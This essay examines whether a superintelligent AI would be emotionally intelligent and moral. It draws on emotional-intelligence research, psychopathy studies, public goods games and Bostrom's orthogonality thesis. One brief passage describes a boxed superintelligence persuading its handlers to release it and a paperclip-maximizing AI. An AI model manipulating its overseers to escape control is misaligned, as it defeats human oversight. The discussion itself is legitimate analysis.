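# Would a superhuman intelligence also be emotionally intelligent and moral?

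## What do emotional intelligence, moral capacity and superhuman intelligence mean?

Emotional intelligence is, roughly, skill at noticing, understanding and handling emotions, both one's own and other people's. Psychologists have studied it seriously since 1990. A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued for more than twenty years about how such a mind would treat people. One hopeful answer is that it would be kinder than we are. On this view, people are cruel and careless because they are emotionally stunted, and a far cleverer mind would not be.

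Set out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Humans do a great deal of harm, to one another and to other animals.
2. They do it because their emotional intelligence is poor.
3. Emotional intelligence grows with general intelligence.
4. So a superintelligence would do less harm than humans do.

Hardly anyone disputes that humans do harm, but whether poor emotional intelligence explains it is a question for psychology. To find out whether emotional skill grows with general intelligence, researchers can first study whether more intelligent people have better emotional skills and behave better, and then whether AI models have gained emotional and moral understanding as they became more capable. The conclusion about superintelligence also depends on whether intelligence limits what a mind can want, whether a superintelligence would discover moral truths and act on them, and whether understanding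 or needing other minds would lead it to care about them. Existing AI models offer a partial check, because researchers can study whether the more capable ones treat others better and whether a model's values come from its ability or its training.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Most people start out with at least some concern for others, so better emotional skill may well lead them to do less harm, because it helps them notice when they are hurting someone. This effect depends on their already having that concern, and the premises give no reason to think that a mind that never had it would gain it.

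In everyday talk, people lump many different things together as "emotional intelligence." For example, a patient waiting for surgery might joke with everyone despite being badly frightened. A nurse and a fraudster posing as a hospital billing clerk could both correctly recognize the patient's fear.

### Emotional intelligence as an ability

The psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer gave the concept its first formal definition in *Emotional Intelligence* (1990). They treated emotional intelligence as a part of social intelligence and defined it as the ability to track one's own and other people's feelings, tell those feelings apart, and use the information to decide what to think and do. In 1997 they sorted these skills into four groups, or branches, and *The Ability Model of Emotional Intelligence* (Mayer, Caruso and Salovey, 2016) revised the list.

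Perceiving emotions means reading them correctly from faces, voices and behaviour, and spotting when an expression is false. Both visitors do this when they see past the patient's jokes. Using emotions means letting feelings help thought, for instance by calling up a feeling to relate to someone else's experience. Either visitor might think back to the night before an operation of their own. Understanding emotions means knowing what causes a feeling, how feelings mix, and which one is likely to come next. The nurse and the fraudster both know that fear tends to give way to relief when someone who seems to be in charge takes over.

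The remaining branch is managing emotions. Mayer and colleagues list managing other people's emotions "to achieve a desired outcome" as its most advanced skill. They don't specify who desires the outcome or what it is, so their description covers both a nurse who calms a patient enough to take in what the surgeon is going to do and a fraudster who calms the patient enough to read out a card number.

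Ability emotional intelligence is the kind measured by tests with better and worse answers. One example is the Situational Test of Emotion Management, which appears in full with its scoring in the supplement to MacCann and Roberts's *Assessing EI* (2008). In one item, a woman called Mei Ling learns by telephone that close relatives are critically ill in hospital. Test-takers pick the most effective of four responses: cry for as long as she likes; ring the rest of the family, to steady herself and get the facts, before going to the hospital; decide that nothing can be done; or go straight to the hospital and question the staff. Of the experts whose judgements set the scoring, 92% chose ringing the family and 8% chose crying. According to the instructions, the most effective response need not be "the nicest thing to do". A fraudster could score as well as a nurse on this item, because it does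 not measure whether the test-taker wishes Mei Ling well.

Critics have long doubted that questions about feelings can have right answers. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) describes how eight psychologists helped determine the correct answers for the newest version of the best-known test, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test. They used scoring manuals built from published research and discussed their disagreements, and the researchers dropped the items that remained in dispute. This is a reasonable answer to the critics, though Mayer, Caruso and Salovey earn royalties from the test. The branch of using emotions, which the 2025 version renames "connecting" emotions, is still the least reliable. Its questions are not very consistent with one another, with a reliability of 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with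 0.70 to 0.75 for the other three branches.

One wording of the model would exclude the fraudster. In the 1997 version, as Mayer and colleagues summarise it, people with the fourth ability regulate emotions "to promote the well-being of oneself and others". Read strictly, this means that a fraudster who leaves the patient worse off is failing at emotional intelligence. But the test does not measure whether people promote well-being. Its questions on managing emotions give credit for picking an effective way to reach "a targeted emotional outcome", and the test designers choose the target.

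### Trait emotional intelligence, and character

Psychologists also use "emotional intelligence" for something quite different, which is how emotionally capable people say they are. They call this trait emotional intelligence and measure it by questionnaire. In *Putting 'Emotional Intelligences' in Their Place*, Hughes and Evans (2018) list the fifteen facets of the most popular questionnaire, which include assertiveness, self-esteem, optimism and happiness as well as empathy. Standard personality measures account for 57% of the variation in trait scores, and Hughes and Evans would rather drop the word "intelligence" and call it personality.

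Hughes and Evans report that correlations between the two kinds of score are often close to zero. Mayer and colleagues found much the same when they gave 3,000 adults in the United States and Canada their ability test and a simpler self-rating measure, made up of 28 statements such as "I manage my emotions well". The correlation was −0.07, so people's ratings of their own skill were almost no use for predicting their test scores.

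The ability version of emotional intelligence is the relevant one for the argument about superintelligence. It is initially somewhat plausible that a mental skill would grow with general intelligence, but much less plausible that a person's sense of being cheerful and assertive would.

But much of the argument's appeal seems to come from a looser, popular use of "emotional intelligence". In 1995 Daniel Goleman, a science journalist at the *New York Times*, published the bestseller *Emotional Intelligence*. According to *Educational Policy on Emotional Intelligence* (Mayer and Cobb, 2000), Goleman presented rudeness and violence as a national problem, reported that scientists had linked high emotional intelligence to helpful behaviour, and wrote that the old-fashioned word for the whole body of skills was "character". He also made optimism and motivation part of emotional intelligence, although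 Salovey and Mayer had earlier described them as possible results of it.

If emotional intelligence means good character, then it is nearly true by definition that people do harm because they lack it. But the next step is then unsupported, because evidence that clever people do well on tests like Mei Ling's is not evidence that they have good characters. Someone who uses the popular meaning for one premise and the ability meaning for the other is talking about two different things. Mayer and Cobb hold that a person can be skilled at reading emotions without being good, and that a person who reads them badly can still behave decently by keeping to ordinary standards of conduct. They leave it to research to establish how closely the ability and good character go together in practice.

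### Empathy and care

Salovey and Mayer, the founders of the field, warned in 1990 that people who use emotional skills antisocially may manipulate others or lead them to "nefarious ends". They also quoted older definitions of social intelligence that amount to little more than manipulation, such as "the ability to manipulate the responses of others". But they suggested that these definitions sounded manipulative from omitting the emotions that might lead a person to behave more kindly. They named empathy as a motive for altruism.

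Salovey and Mayer defined empathy as "the ability to comprehend another's feelings and to re-experience them oneself", which combines two things that are better separated. Cognitive empathy is working out correctly what another being feels or thinks, while affective empathy is sharing the feeling. Asking someone to name the emotion in a photograph of a face tests cognitive empathy. To measure affective empathy, psychologists have used statements such as "It makes me sad to see a lonely stranger in a group", which Salovey and Mayer quote from an early questionnaire.

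The fraudster has plenty of cognitive empathy, which he needs to deceive people. He may feel none of the patient's fear, or he may feel some of it and carry on anyway. Since the second case is possible, a lack of affective empathy does not explain his conduct, or at least not fully.

He lacks care, in the sense of wanting another being to fare well for its own sake. Sharing a feeling can lead to care, but it doesn't always. Some psychologists think that some helping is a way for people to end their own bad mood, an idea that Salovey and Mayer mention in passing. A visitor who cannot bear the patient's fear might sit down and help, but walking off the ward would end the visitor's discomfort just as well. After twenty years of frightened patients, the nurse may no longer feel much of their fear, but she still wants them to be all right, and she checks on this one again at the end of her shift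 without being asked.

Of these three, only cognitive empathy is plainly a matter of getting something right, so greater intelligence would most obviously improve that one. The definitions cannot settle whether the other two tend to come with it.

### Moral judgement and moral motivation

Morality can be divided in a similar way, into working out which actions are right or wrong (moral judgement) and being moved to act on that judgement (moral motivation). In an old intelligence-test question that Salovey and Mayer describe, test-takers say what they would do if they found a stamped, addressed letter lying on the pavement. Answering well takes some social knowledge and perhaps some morality, but test-takers earn the mark for knowing what to do with the letter, whether or not they would post a real one. Mayer and Cobb cite a definition from the movement to teach character in schools, which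 lists knowing ethical values, caring about them and acting on them as separate parts of good character.

The fraudster may know that robbing a frightened patient is wrong and be able to explain why. Philosophers called motivational internalists hold that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. On their view, he must either feel some motivation to be honest or not sincerely believe what he says about right and wrong. Their opponents think he can sincerely believe it without feeling any such motivation.

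Caring about someone is also different from being moral. Suppose the nurse grows so fond of this patient that she gets the operation moved up, ahead of people who are sicker. She cares, but her judgement is poor. A colleague who cannot stand the patient, but refuses to lie about the risks of the surgery because lying would be wrong, has moral motivation without much care. So a prediction that a superintelligence would be "moral" could mean that it would know what is right, do what is right, or be fond of us.

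### Superintelligence and its goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines a superintelligence as a mind that is far better than the cleverest humans at almost everything. His examples are social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. He leaves open what it is made of, so it could be a computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, because it was good at only one thing. Corporations and the scientific community do not qualify either, because they are not integrated enough to count as a single intellect; nobody can have a conversation with the scientific community, for example.

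Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes social skills, so a machine that was brilliant at physics but hopeless with people would not qualify. Salovey and Mayer defined emotional intelligence as a part of social intelligence, so a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would also be skilled at reading and handling feelings. This answers part of the question about emotional intelligence, but only by definition, and it gives no reason to expect that the powerful machines people actually build will all have such skills.

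The stipulated skill also doesn't have to serve anyone but its owner. Bostrom thinks that even a superintelligence on an isolated computer, able to communicate only through text, might get out by persuading its handlers to release it. It could do that without liking them, though it would have to understand them very well.

Bostrom treats morality in the same divided way. He writes that a superintelligence could outdo us at ethics "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". He means that where ethical questions have correct answers that can be reached by reasoning and weighing evidence, a better reasoner would answer them more accurately. A superintelligence could also help people with their own moral judgements. People unsure how to value an outcome could ask it to estimate what they would have concluded after very long and careful thought, and people worried about having phrased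 a request badly could ask it to work out what they meant.

Bostrom says that the designers of a superintelligence would have to specify its original motivations, and he urges them to give it philanthropic values. He would have little need to urge this if he thought that intelligence alone produced such values. He also says that the designers might build it to serve only themselves, or that well-meaning programmers might make a mistake. In his example of such a mistake, a machine whose supreme goal is to manufacture paperclips starts turning the earth into paperclip factories.

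Instrumental intelligence is skill at achieving whatever goals an agent has. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. For the fraudster, the patient's calm is an instrumental goal, and the final goal is money or whatever he plans to spend it on. The nurse also has practical reasons to want the patient calm, but the patient's well-being is a final goal for her, and having that goal is what it means for her to care.

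Bostrom says that a true friend also wants to go on caring about you, which suggests a way to tell the two kinds of goal apart. The nurse would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to patients, because she would do less for them if she took it. The fraudster would lose nothing by no longer caring about the patient's calm once the money had arrived.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) later turned the separation of skill from goals into a general claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Some people will object that this idea of intelligence is too narrow. Bostrom's own 2003 definition includes "general wisdom", which he does not define, and we ordinarily hesitate to call anyone wise who devotes a life to swindling the sick. Intelligence can be defined to include wisdom in this moral sense.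 A superintelligence would then be good by definition, but a machine's skill at science, or at reading faces, would no longer be enough to show that it was superintelligent.

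## Does poor emotional intelligence explain the harm people do?

Poor emotional intelligence explains part of the harm people do. People who have trouble controlling their emotions report somewhat more aggression than others do, and better control would probably spare some of their victims. But many people understand well how their victims feel and harm them anyway, and some of the largest harms don't depend on anyone misreading other people.

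The fraudster on the hospital ward is a counterexample to the crude claim that people hurt one another because they can't tell what others feel. A more serious version of the claim concerns the human species as a whole. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human moral psychology suits small groups with simple tools and is inadequate for the powers modern technology has given us. Our ancestors could affect only the people around them, and only in the near future, and Persson and Savulescu think we have inherited feelings suited to those conditions. We care much more about family and friends than about strangers, and more about next week than about the next century. Our sympathy barely grows with the number of victims. We feel guiltier about harm we cause than about harm we allow, and when millions of people cause something together,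 hardly any of them feels responsible.

These limits did less damage when the worst a person could do was kill a few neighbours. Persson and Savulescu also point out that harming is easier than helping. Almost any driver could kill several people by steering into a crowd, but very few will ever get the chance to save that many. Technology makes the problem worse. A handful of people with an engineered virus might kill millions, and billions of people who wish nobody ill can together damage the climate. Persson and Savulescu most fear what they call Ultimate Harm, an event that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible for ever.

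I find much of this persuasive as a description of people, but it does not show that we lack emotional intelligence in the ability sense. Most of the limits listed are on how much we care or how responsible we feel. Someone who picks the best answer to the question about Mei Ling may still be unmoved by ten thousand deaths abroad. Persson and Savulescu propose strengthening altruism and the sense of justice through education and perhaps drugs or genetic changes. In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), they had already warned against making people cleverer without making them morally better, since cleverer people would sooner find new ways to do great harm.

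A mind without these human biases would not necessarily be kind. It could be impartial between neighbours and strangers because it cared about neither.

### Emotional control and aggression

Psychologists can test a narrower claim, that people with poorer emotional skills do more harm. The largest body of evidence concerns emotion regulation, which is how people influence what emotions they have and how they express them. It belongs to the branch of emotional intelligence that Mayer and colleagues call managing emotions. In *Emotion Regulation and Aggression*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2025) pooled 171 studies with 252,605 participants. They define aggression as behaviour meant to harm someone who wants to avoid the harm.

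They calculated three main correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the two scores do not rise or fall together. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one score that goes along with variation in the other.

| What people said about themselves | Correlation with aggression | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| They have difficulty regulating their emotions | 0.248 | 6.2% |
| They use maladaptive strategies, such as brooding on anger or suppressing feelings | 0.329 | 10.8% |
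| They use adaptive strategies, such as looking at the situation in a different way | −0.090 | 0.8% |

Smith and colleagues also express the results as comparisons between two people picked at random. The more aggressive person has more difficulty regulating emotions in 58% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In 52.7% of pairs, the more aggressive person uses adaptive strategies less.

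The researchers then corrected for the possibility that small studies with striking results are more likely to be published. The first two correlations rose slightly, to 0.281 and 0.355. The correlation for adaptive strategies was now −0.106, but its margin of error just included zero, so it was no longer statistically significant. Knowing good ways to calm down may therefore have little or no relation to how aggressive a person is.

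The last column of the table does not show what share of aggression poor regulation *causes*. In 155 of the 171 studies, researchers measured both at a single point in time, so they could not tell which came first. Someone who is always getting into fights has more anger to regulate. A violent childhood or heavy drinking could also cause both the aggression and the trouble with emotions. All the studies relied on self-report, and people who are frank about one failing may be frank about others. The measures also overlap. The researchers counted brooding on anger as a way of regulating emotion, and anger and hostility as types of aggression, so part of the link they found comes from measuring anger on both sides.

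Even in a flawless study, a share of variation measures only differences between people. If every driver in a town were equally drunk, drunkenness would explain none of the difference between the drivers who crash and those who don't, although it might cause most of the crashes. Similarly, if all humans share the limits that Persson and Savulescu describe, comparing humans with one another won't reveal how much damage those limits do. The figure of 6% therefore doesn't refute the claim about the species, but it is evidence against the idea that poor emotional control accounts for most of the difference between harmful and harmless people.

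Most studies of regulation difficulties in the meta-analysis used a questionnaire with separate scales for different problems. Losing control of one's impulses had the strongest correlation with aggression (0.343), and paying little attention to one's own feelings had the weakest (0.080), which is well under 1% of the variation. So aggressive people differ from others mostly in how they act when upset, and they notice that they are upset almost as readily as anyone else.

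Smith and colleagues also separated reactive aggression, which is a response to a threat or provocation, from proactive aggression, which people use to get something they want. Difficulty regulating emotions correlated at 0.404 with reactive aggression and 0.222 with proactive aggression. These figures come from only nine and eight studies respectively, but the difference is what one would expect. Better control of his temper might stop a man from punching a stranger in a bar, but it is less likely to stop someone who spends a week planning a robbery. Because the definition of aggression requires an intention to harm, none of these figures covers pollution, neglect or carelessness.

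All of this evidence comes from people's descriptions of themselves, which are a poor guide to their tested ability. Smith and colleagues deliberately left out nearly every measure of emotional intelligence. *Evidence on the Relationship Between Emotional Intelligence and Risk Behavior* (Sánchez-López, Fernández-Berrocal and colleagues, 2022) lists a study that did test ability, in which 243 Americans aged 18 and 19 took the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test. Those with higher scores tended to behave less aggressively, with a correlation of −0.25. That is about the same size as the correlation for regulation difficulties, though one study of teenagers is limited evidence.

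### Emotional skill as a tool for manipulation

If people did harm mainly because they failed to understand others, those who understand others well should rarely use that understanding against them. Davis and Nichols (2016), in *Does Emotional Intelligence have a "Dark" Side?*, reviewed 34 papers in which high emotional intelligence was linked to bad outcomes for the person who had it or for others.

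The most useful of these is *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence* (2011), by the psychologist Stéphane Côté and colleagues. They used the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test to measure how much 252 adults knew about managing emotions. They also measured the adults' Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate and exploit others for one's own ends. The more Machiavellian people treated others worse, and this link was stronger among those who knew more about managing emotions. People with more of this knowledge did not treat others worse overall.

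In a companion study, Côté and colleagues found the same pattern for good behavior. Among people who knew more about managing emotions, those who cared more about being moral were especially likely to cooperate in a game where cooperating meant giving something up. This is what one would expect if knowing how to manage emotions helps people pursue their goals, whether good or bad.

Other studies in the review support this conclusion. Emotionally intelligent people are generally less inclined to make others feel worse on purpose, but a study of 369 people found this relationship much weaker among disagreeable people. In another study, people who rated themselves as good at perceiving and expressing emotion could fake emotions more convincingly and for longer. A third compared 56 men and found that sex offenders scored higher at perceiving emotions than other prisoners did. The sample is too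 small to show that sex offenders in general are perceptive, but being unusually bad at reading faces evidently doesn't explain why these men offended.

The review doesn't show how common such cases are, because Davis and Nichols looked for harmful effects and kept only papers that reported statistically significant results. They excluded 14 papers that raised the possibility of a harmful effect but didn't find a significant one. Researchers who didn't select their evidence this way have mostly found that people with better emotional skills tend to have somewhat better character. In *The Relationship Between the Three Models of Emotional Intelligence and Psychopathy*, Gómez-Leal, Gutiérrez-Cobo and colleagues (2018) reviewed 29 studies and found that people who do well on ability tests of emotional intelligence usually have fewer psychopathic traits. Results were inconsistent in studies that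 used self-ratings instead.

Haag, Poirier and Bellinghausen (2024), in *Emotional intelligence and the dark triad*, tested 231 French managers and sorted them into a more and a less emotionally skilled group. The more skilled managers were slightly less Machiavellian, by about a third of a standard deviation, and the groups did not differ in narcissism or psychopathy. However, the managers rated their own dark traits, and none had an extreme score.

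The typical emotionally skilled person is probably a little less manipulative than average. But emotionally skilled people who do manipulate others are a better guide to a mind that might begin without any concern for others.

### Do psychopathic people understand what others feel?

Psychopathy is the best-known supposed example of understanding other people without caring about them. It is a cluster of traits that includes callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse, often together with impulsive or criminal behaviour. Clinicians usually assess it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which has 20 items scored from 0 to 2. The conventional cut-off for clinical psychopathy is 25 or 30 out of 40. Psychologists also use questionnaires to measure milder psychopathic traits in the general population.

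According to a popular theory, psychopathic people lack affective empathy but have normal cognitive empathy, so they know when someone is frightened but it doesn't bother them. Burghart, Sahm and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy*, explain that the theory is appealing because charming and manipulating people seems to require some understanding of what they think and feel. If the theory is right, psychopathy is a clear counterexample to the argument.

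The evidence is messy. In *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, Burghart and Mier (2022) pooled 72 articles covering 15,016 people and found that psychopathy correlated negatively with both kinds of empathy: concern for people who are suffering (−0.29) and taking other people's perspectives (−0.22).

But every empathy score in that meta-analysis came from a questionnaire that asks people about their own habits. Someone who could easily take your point of view but never bothers to would get a low score. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* suggests that not bothering may be a better explanation than inability. Highly psychopathic prisoners reported less concern and less perspective-taking than other prisoners, but the difference in perspective-taking was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the difference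 in concern.

Tests with right and wrong answers avoid this difficulty, but their results also conflict. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies in which 7,463 people had to work out what someone else was thinking or feeling. People with more psychopathic traits did worse, and it made no difference whether the task was about thoughts or feelings. The deficit was larger for callous and manipulative traits than for impulsive and antisocial ones, which doesn't fit well with the idea that manipulators are expert mind-readers.

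Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2025, finding little evidence that psychopathic people differ from others in either kind of empathy. Their review, summarized in Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, covered 66 studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist, with 5,711 participants. Of the 1,672 results those studies reported on empathy or on recognizing emotions, 89% were not statistically significant.

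Counting insignificant results is a crude method because small studies often miss real but modest effects. Larsen and colleagues had to use it because more than a third of the studies had not published the statistics needed for a proper meta-analysis. Still, the count is hard to dismiss. If the true correlation between psychopathy and empathy were −0.2, a study of average size, about 87 participants, would produce a significant result a little under half the time, by a rough calculation. Only 11% of the results were significant. Null results were also more common in the studies with more statistical power, which is the opposite of what a real deficit should produce.

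Part of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers measure empathy. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, Utanğaç and Lander (2026) gave 227 people in Britain a questionnaire and a test with 40 photographs of people in emotional situations. For each photograph, participants tried to pick the right emotion from four options, then rated how much they empathized with the person.

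People with more psychopathic traits rated themselves as much worse at understanding others (a correlation of −0.54), but they did about as well as everyone else on the test of understanding (−0.04 after adjusting for age and sex). They did report feeling less for the people in the photographs. Across the whole sample, people's ratings of their own cognitive empathy were almost unrelated to their test scores. These results fit the popular theory, but the participants were students and ordinary members of the public, and the test of understanding was not very reliable.

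In *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy*, Flórez, Ferrer and colleagues (2022) used a different test. They asked 204 inmates of a Spanish prison to judge what people were feeling from photographs of their eyes. After the researchers took age into account, inmates' scores on the Psychopathy Checklist did not predict how well they did on the test.

People can also have an ability that they don't use unless asked. Utanğaç and Lander cite a brain-imaging study of psychopathic offenders who watched other people's emotions. Brain regions involved in empathy responded less in the offenders than in other people, but responded almost normally when the researchers told the offenders to empathize. Burghart and Mier describe a similar result among 22 parolees. Brain activity is only indirect evidence of feeling, but if these findings hold up, some psychopathic people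 can empathize but seldom do, and improving their ability would not fix that.

I doubt that cognitive empathy is perfectly intact in psychopathic people as a group, because the meta-analysis by Song and colleagues is hard to dismiss. But the argument about superintelligence doesn't depend on the group average. Even if the correlation of −0.22 between psychopathy and perspective-taking is accurate, the more psychopathic of two randomly chosen people will still report more perspective-taking about 43% of the time. Many callous people must therefore understand others at least as well as kinder people do, and a small average deficit cannot explain their callousness.

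Finding no deficit at all is also less strange than it sounds. Lack of empathy is one of the traits clinicians rate on the Psychopathy Checklist, but Larsen and colleagues suggest that clinicians' impressions differ from what the people they assess can actually do. Perhaps the clinicians are noticing a lack of care, which tests of cognitive and affective empathy do not measure.

A similar gap may exist between moral judgement and moral motivation. Larsen reports that psychopathic people differ only subtly from others on tests of moral judgement, and that even these differences are not robust. If so, many of them know they are doing wrong.

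### Harm from conviction and from partial sympathy

Callous people are a small minority, so they can't account for most of the harm that humans do. The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue in *Virtuous Violence* (2014) that most violence is morally motivated, meaning that the people who commit it feel it is right or even their duty. A father beats his son to teach him respect. A family kills a daughter who has "dishonoured" it, and its neighbours approve. Gang members avenge a friend because they would be ashamed not to. Fiske and Rai think that such people are trying to protect or repair relationships to fit their culture's idea of what those relationships should be.

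A person can do all of this with excellent emotional understanding. Someone who sets out to punish or humiliate an enemy wants the enemy to suffer, and has to know what will hurt. He may also feel strong affective empathy for his dead friend. If we think he acts wrongly, the fault is in his moral judgement, or in his willingness to let loyalty outweigh everything else.

It's difficult to establish that *most* violence is morally motivated. People who have hurt someone have a reason to say afterwards that the victim deserved it, and some come to believe it. Robbery and much drunken fighting don't fit well either. But it would be odd to explain crusades, purges and blood feuds without mentioning that the participants thought they were in the right. Even if Fiske and Rai are right about only a quarter of violence, a great deal of harm comes from people with strong moral motivation.

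The psychologist Paul Bloom goes further and blames empathy itself for some of the harm. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he compares affective empathy to a spotlight because it focuses concern on one person and leaves out everyone else. He describes an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues about a fictional ten-year-old, Sheri Summers, who has a fatal disease and is on a waiting list for treatment. Participants could move her up the list, ahead of children in greater need, and were much more likely to do so if the researchers had first asked them to imagine how she felt. The nurse who got her patient's operation moved up out of fondness made the same mistake.

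Empathy for the victims of an attack can also make people more eager to bomb the attackers' city. Bloom prefers what he calls compassion, which amounts to care guided by moral judgement.

A defender of the original argument could reply that the people in these examples are not emotionally intelligent enough, and that if the participants had empathized with every child on the list, they would have left Sheri where she was. That may be true, but no one can share the feelings of everybody on a long waiting list, let alone everybody in a country. People correct for the bias by applying a rule, such as treating the sickest first, and they follow it because they think the other children matter too. A mind with far more capacity than ours might be able to model every child's feelings at once, but it would still need a reason to care about them.

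### Social dilemmas

Some harm comes from social dilemmas rather than from cruelty, conviction or bias. In a social dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, yet all of them do worse if nobody cooperates. Economists study these dilemmas with the public goods game, which researchers now also give to AI models.

Suppose four players each start with 100 points and privately decide whether to put them into a shared pool. The organizer multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, including any who put in nothing.

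If everyone contributes, the pool holds 400 points and grows to 640, so each player ends with 160. If nobody contributes, they all end with the 100 they started with. If three contribute and one does not, the pool holds 300 points and grows to 480, so each player receives 120. The three contributors end with 120, while the free-rider also keeps her original 100 and ends with 220.

A player deciding what to do faces these possibilities:

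| How many of the other three contribute | Your points if you contribute | Your points if you keep yours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 140 |
| 2 | 120 | 180 |
| 3 | 160 | 220 |

Whatever the others do, you end up 60 points better off if you keep your 100 points than if you contribute them all, because each point you contribute returns only 0.4 points to you (1.6 divided by four). The other 1.2 points go to the other players. If all four players reason this way, they end with 100 points each, when they could have had 160 each by contributing everything.

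Neither the free-rider nor the contributors have misread anybody. She may know exactly how annoyed they will be, and they may know exactly what she is thinking. In real life, people talk beforehand, and emotional skill can help them judge whose promises to believe. It can also help a free-rider make a convincing promise that she later breaks.

Caring about the other players does change the outcome. When you contribute, you lose 60 points and the other three players gain 120 between them. You will therefore contribute, whatever you expect them to do, if you value each of their points at more than half of one of your own. If you don't value their points at all, you won't contribute, however well you understand them.

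Rules can also change how much people cooperate. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had people play repeatedly in groups of four, with the same return of 0.4 on each point contributed. Without fines, contributions fell over the rounds. When players could pay to fine one another, contributions rose, and in groups that stayed together they came close to the maximum. The players' emotional intelligence presumably did not change between the two versions of the game.

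Overfishing has much the same structure. A captain who catches less mostly leaves more fish for the other boats, and he can know this while liking the other captains. Persson and Savulescu treat climate change as this kind of problem, and a larger game shows why their point about diluted responsibility matters. With 1,000 players and the same multiplier, a contribution of 100 points still creates 160, but each player gets only 0.16 of a point. Someone who keeps her 100 points deprives the other 999 of almost 160 points in total, but none of them loses enough to be upset, so even a perfect reader of emotions would see no distress.

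## Are more intelligent people more emotionally able or better behaved?

More intelligent people score higher on tests of emotional skill, though often not by much. This gives some support, among humans, to the argument's third step, that emotional intelligence grows with general intelligence. The evidence on conduct is more mixed. Fewer intelligent people have convictions for violence, but much of the better behaviour that researchers have found among them has causes that a machine might not share.

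### Emotional intelligence and IQ

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. Later researchers found the same pattern in mental tests. For example, people with large vocabularies tend to be better than average at remembering strings of digits and at rotating shapes in their heads. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and call whatever the tests share *g*, or general intelligence. An IQ score is an estimate of *g*.

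Psychologists still disagree about what *g* is. *How Multidimensional Is Emotional Intelligence?* (Simonet, Miller and colleagues, 2021) describes two views. One is that *g* is a single broad capacity that helps with every mental task. The other is that *g* results from many separate abilities strengthening one another over time.

If emotional intelligence is a kind of intelligence, scores on emotional tests should correlate with scores on all other mental tests. *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence* (MacCann, Joseph and colleagues, 2014) compared several statistical models of how people's scores on the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso emotional intelligence test relate to their scores on ordinary mental tests. The best model had general intelligence (*g*) at the top, broad abilities in the middle, and individual tests at the bottom. Emotional intelligence was one of the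 broad abilities, alongside visual processing and fluid intelligence, which is skill at solving unfamiliar problems. A model that treated the emotional skills as separate abilities fitted almost as well. *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren, 2019) found further support for the layered model using different tests on 830 people.

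How closely emotional skill follows IQ depends heavily on the test used. Haag, Bellinghausen and Jilinskaya-Pandey (2021), in *QEPro*, gave 1,035 French managers a new test of emotional intelligence and a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. They compare their result with earlier figures for two other emotional intelligence tests. Simonet and colleagues add another figure for one of these, the Geneva Emotional Competence Test. The last column is a rough estimate of how often the better reasoner of two randomly chosen people would also have the higher emotional score, where chance would give 50%.

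| Test of emotional intelligence | Correlation with reasoning | Better reasoner also scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test, cited by Haag and colleagues | 0.19 | 56% |
| QEPro, French managers | 0.28 | 59% |
| Geneva test, 821 American students | 0.35 | 61% |
| Geneva test, figure from its developers | 0.60 | 70% |

The two Geneva figures no doubt differ partly because Simonet and colleagues measured reasoning with only nine puzzles and a six-minute limit. A short test gives rough scores, which lower a correlation. Some of the Geneva questions are also close to being reasoning puzzles. Test-takers read whether an event was unexpected, whether it got in the way of someone's goal and who caused it, then work out which of 14 emotions the person would feel. A logical person could probably do quite well on these questions without being very good with people.

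Learning also matters for emotional ability. Völker (2020), in *An Examination of Ability Emotional Intelligence*, gave the Geneva test to 188 students and found that scores on most of its sections correlated mainly with general knowledge, verbal fluency and vocabulary.

The section of the Geneva test on regulating one's own emotions is an exception. Among the American students, reasoning ability had an average correlation of 0.29 with recognising emotions, understanding them and managing other people's, but −0.03 with regulating one's own. Völker also found that regulation was the skill least related to the others. This is a problem for the argument, because the studies that Smith and colleagues pooled linked aggression to trouble regulating emotions. The result may not be general, since Simonet and colleagues note that researchers using the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test have found otherwise.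 The Geneva section also asks people what they would think or do when upset, which makes it more like a self-description than a test of skill.

IQ is only weakly and unreliably linked to trait emotional intelligence, which is measured by self-ratings. Gillioz, Nicolet-dit-Félix and Fiori (2023), in *Emotional Intelligence and Emotional Hypersensitivity in Gifted Individuals*, report that researchers have variously found higher trait scores among gifted people, lower scores and no difference. They also cite a meta-analysis in which gifted people had slightly higher emotional intelligence, but only on ability tests.

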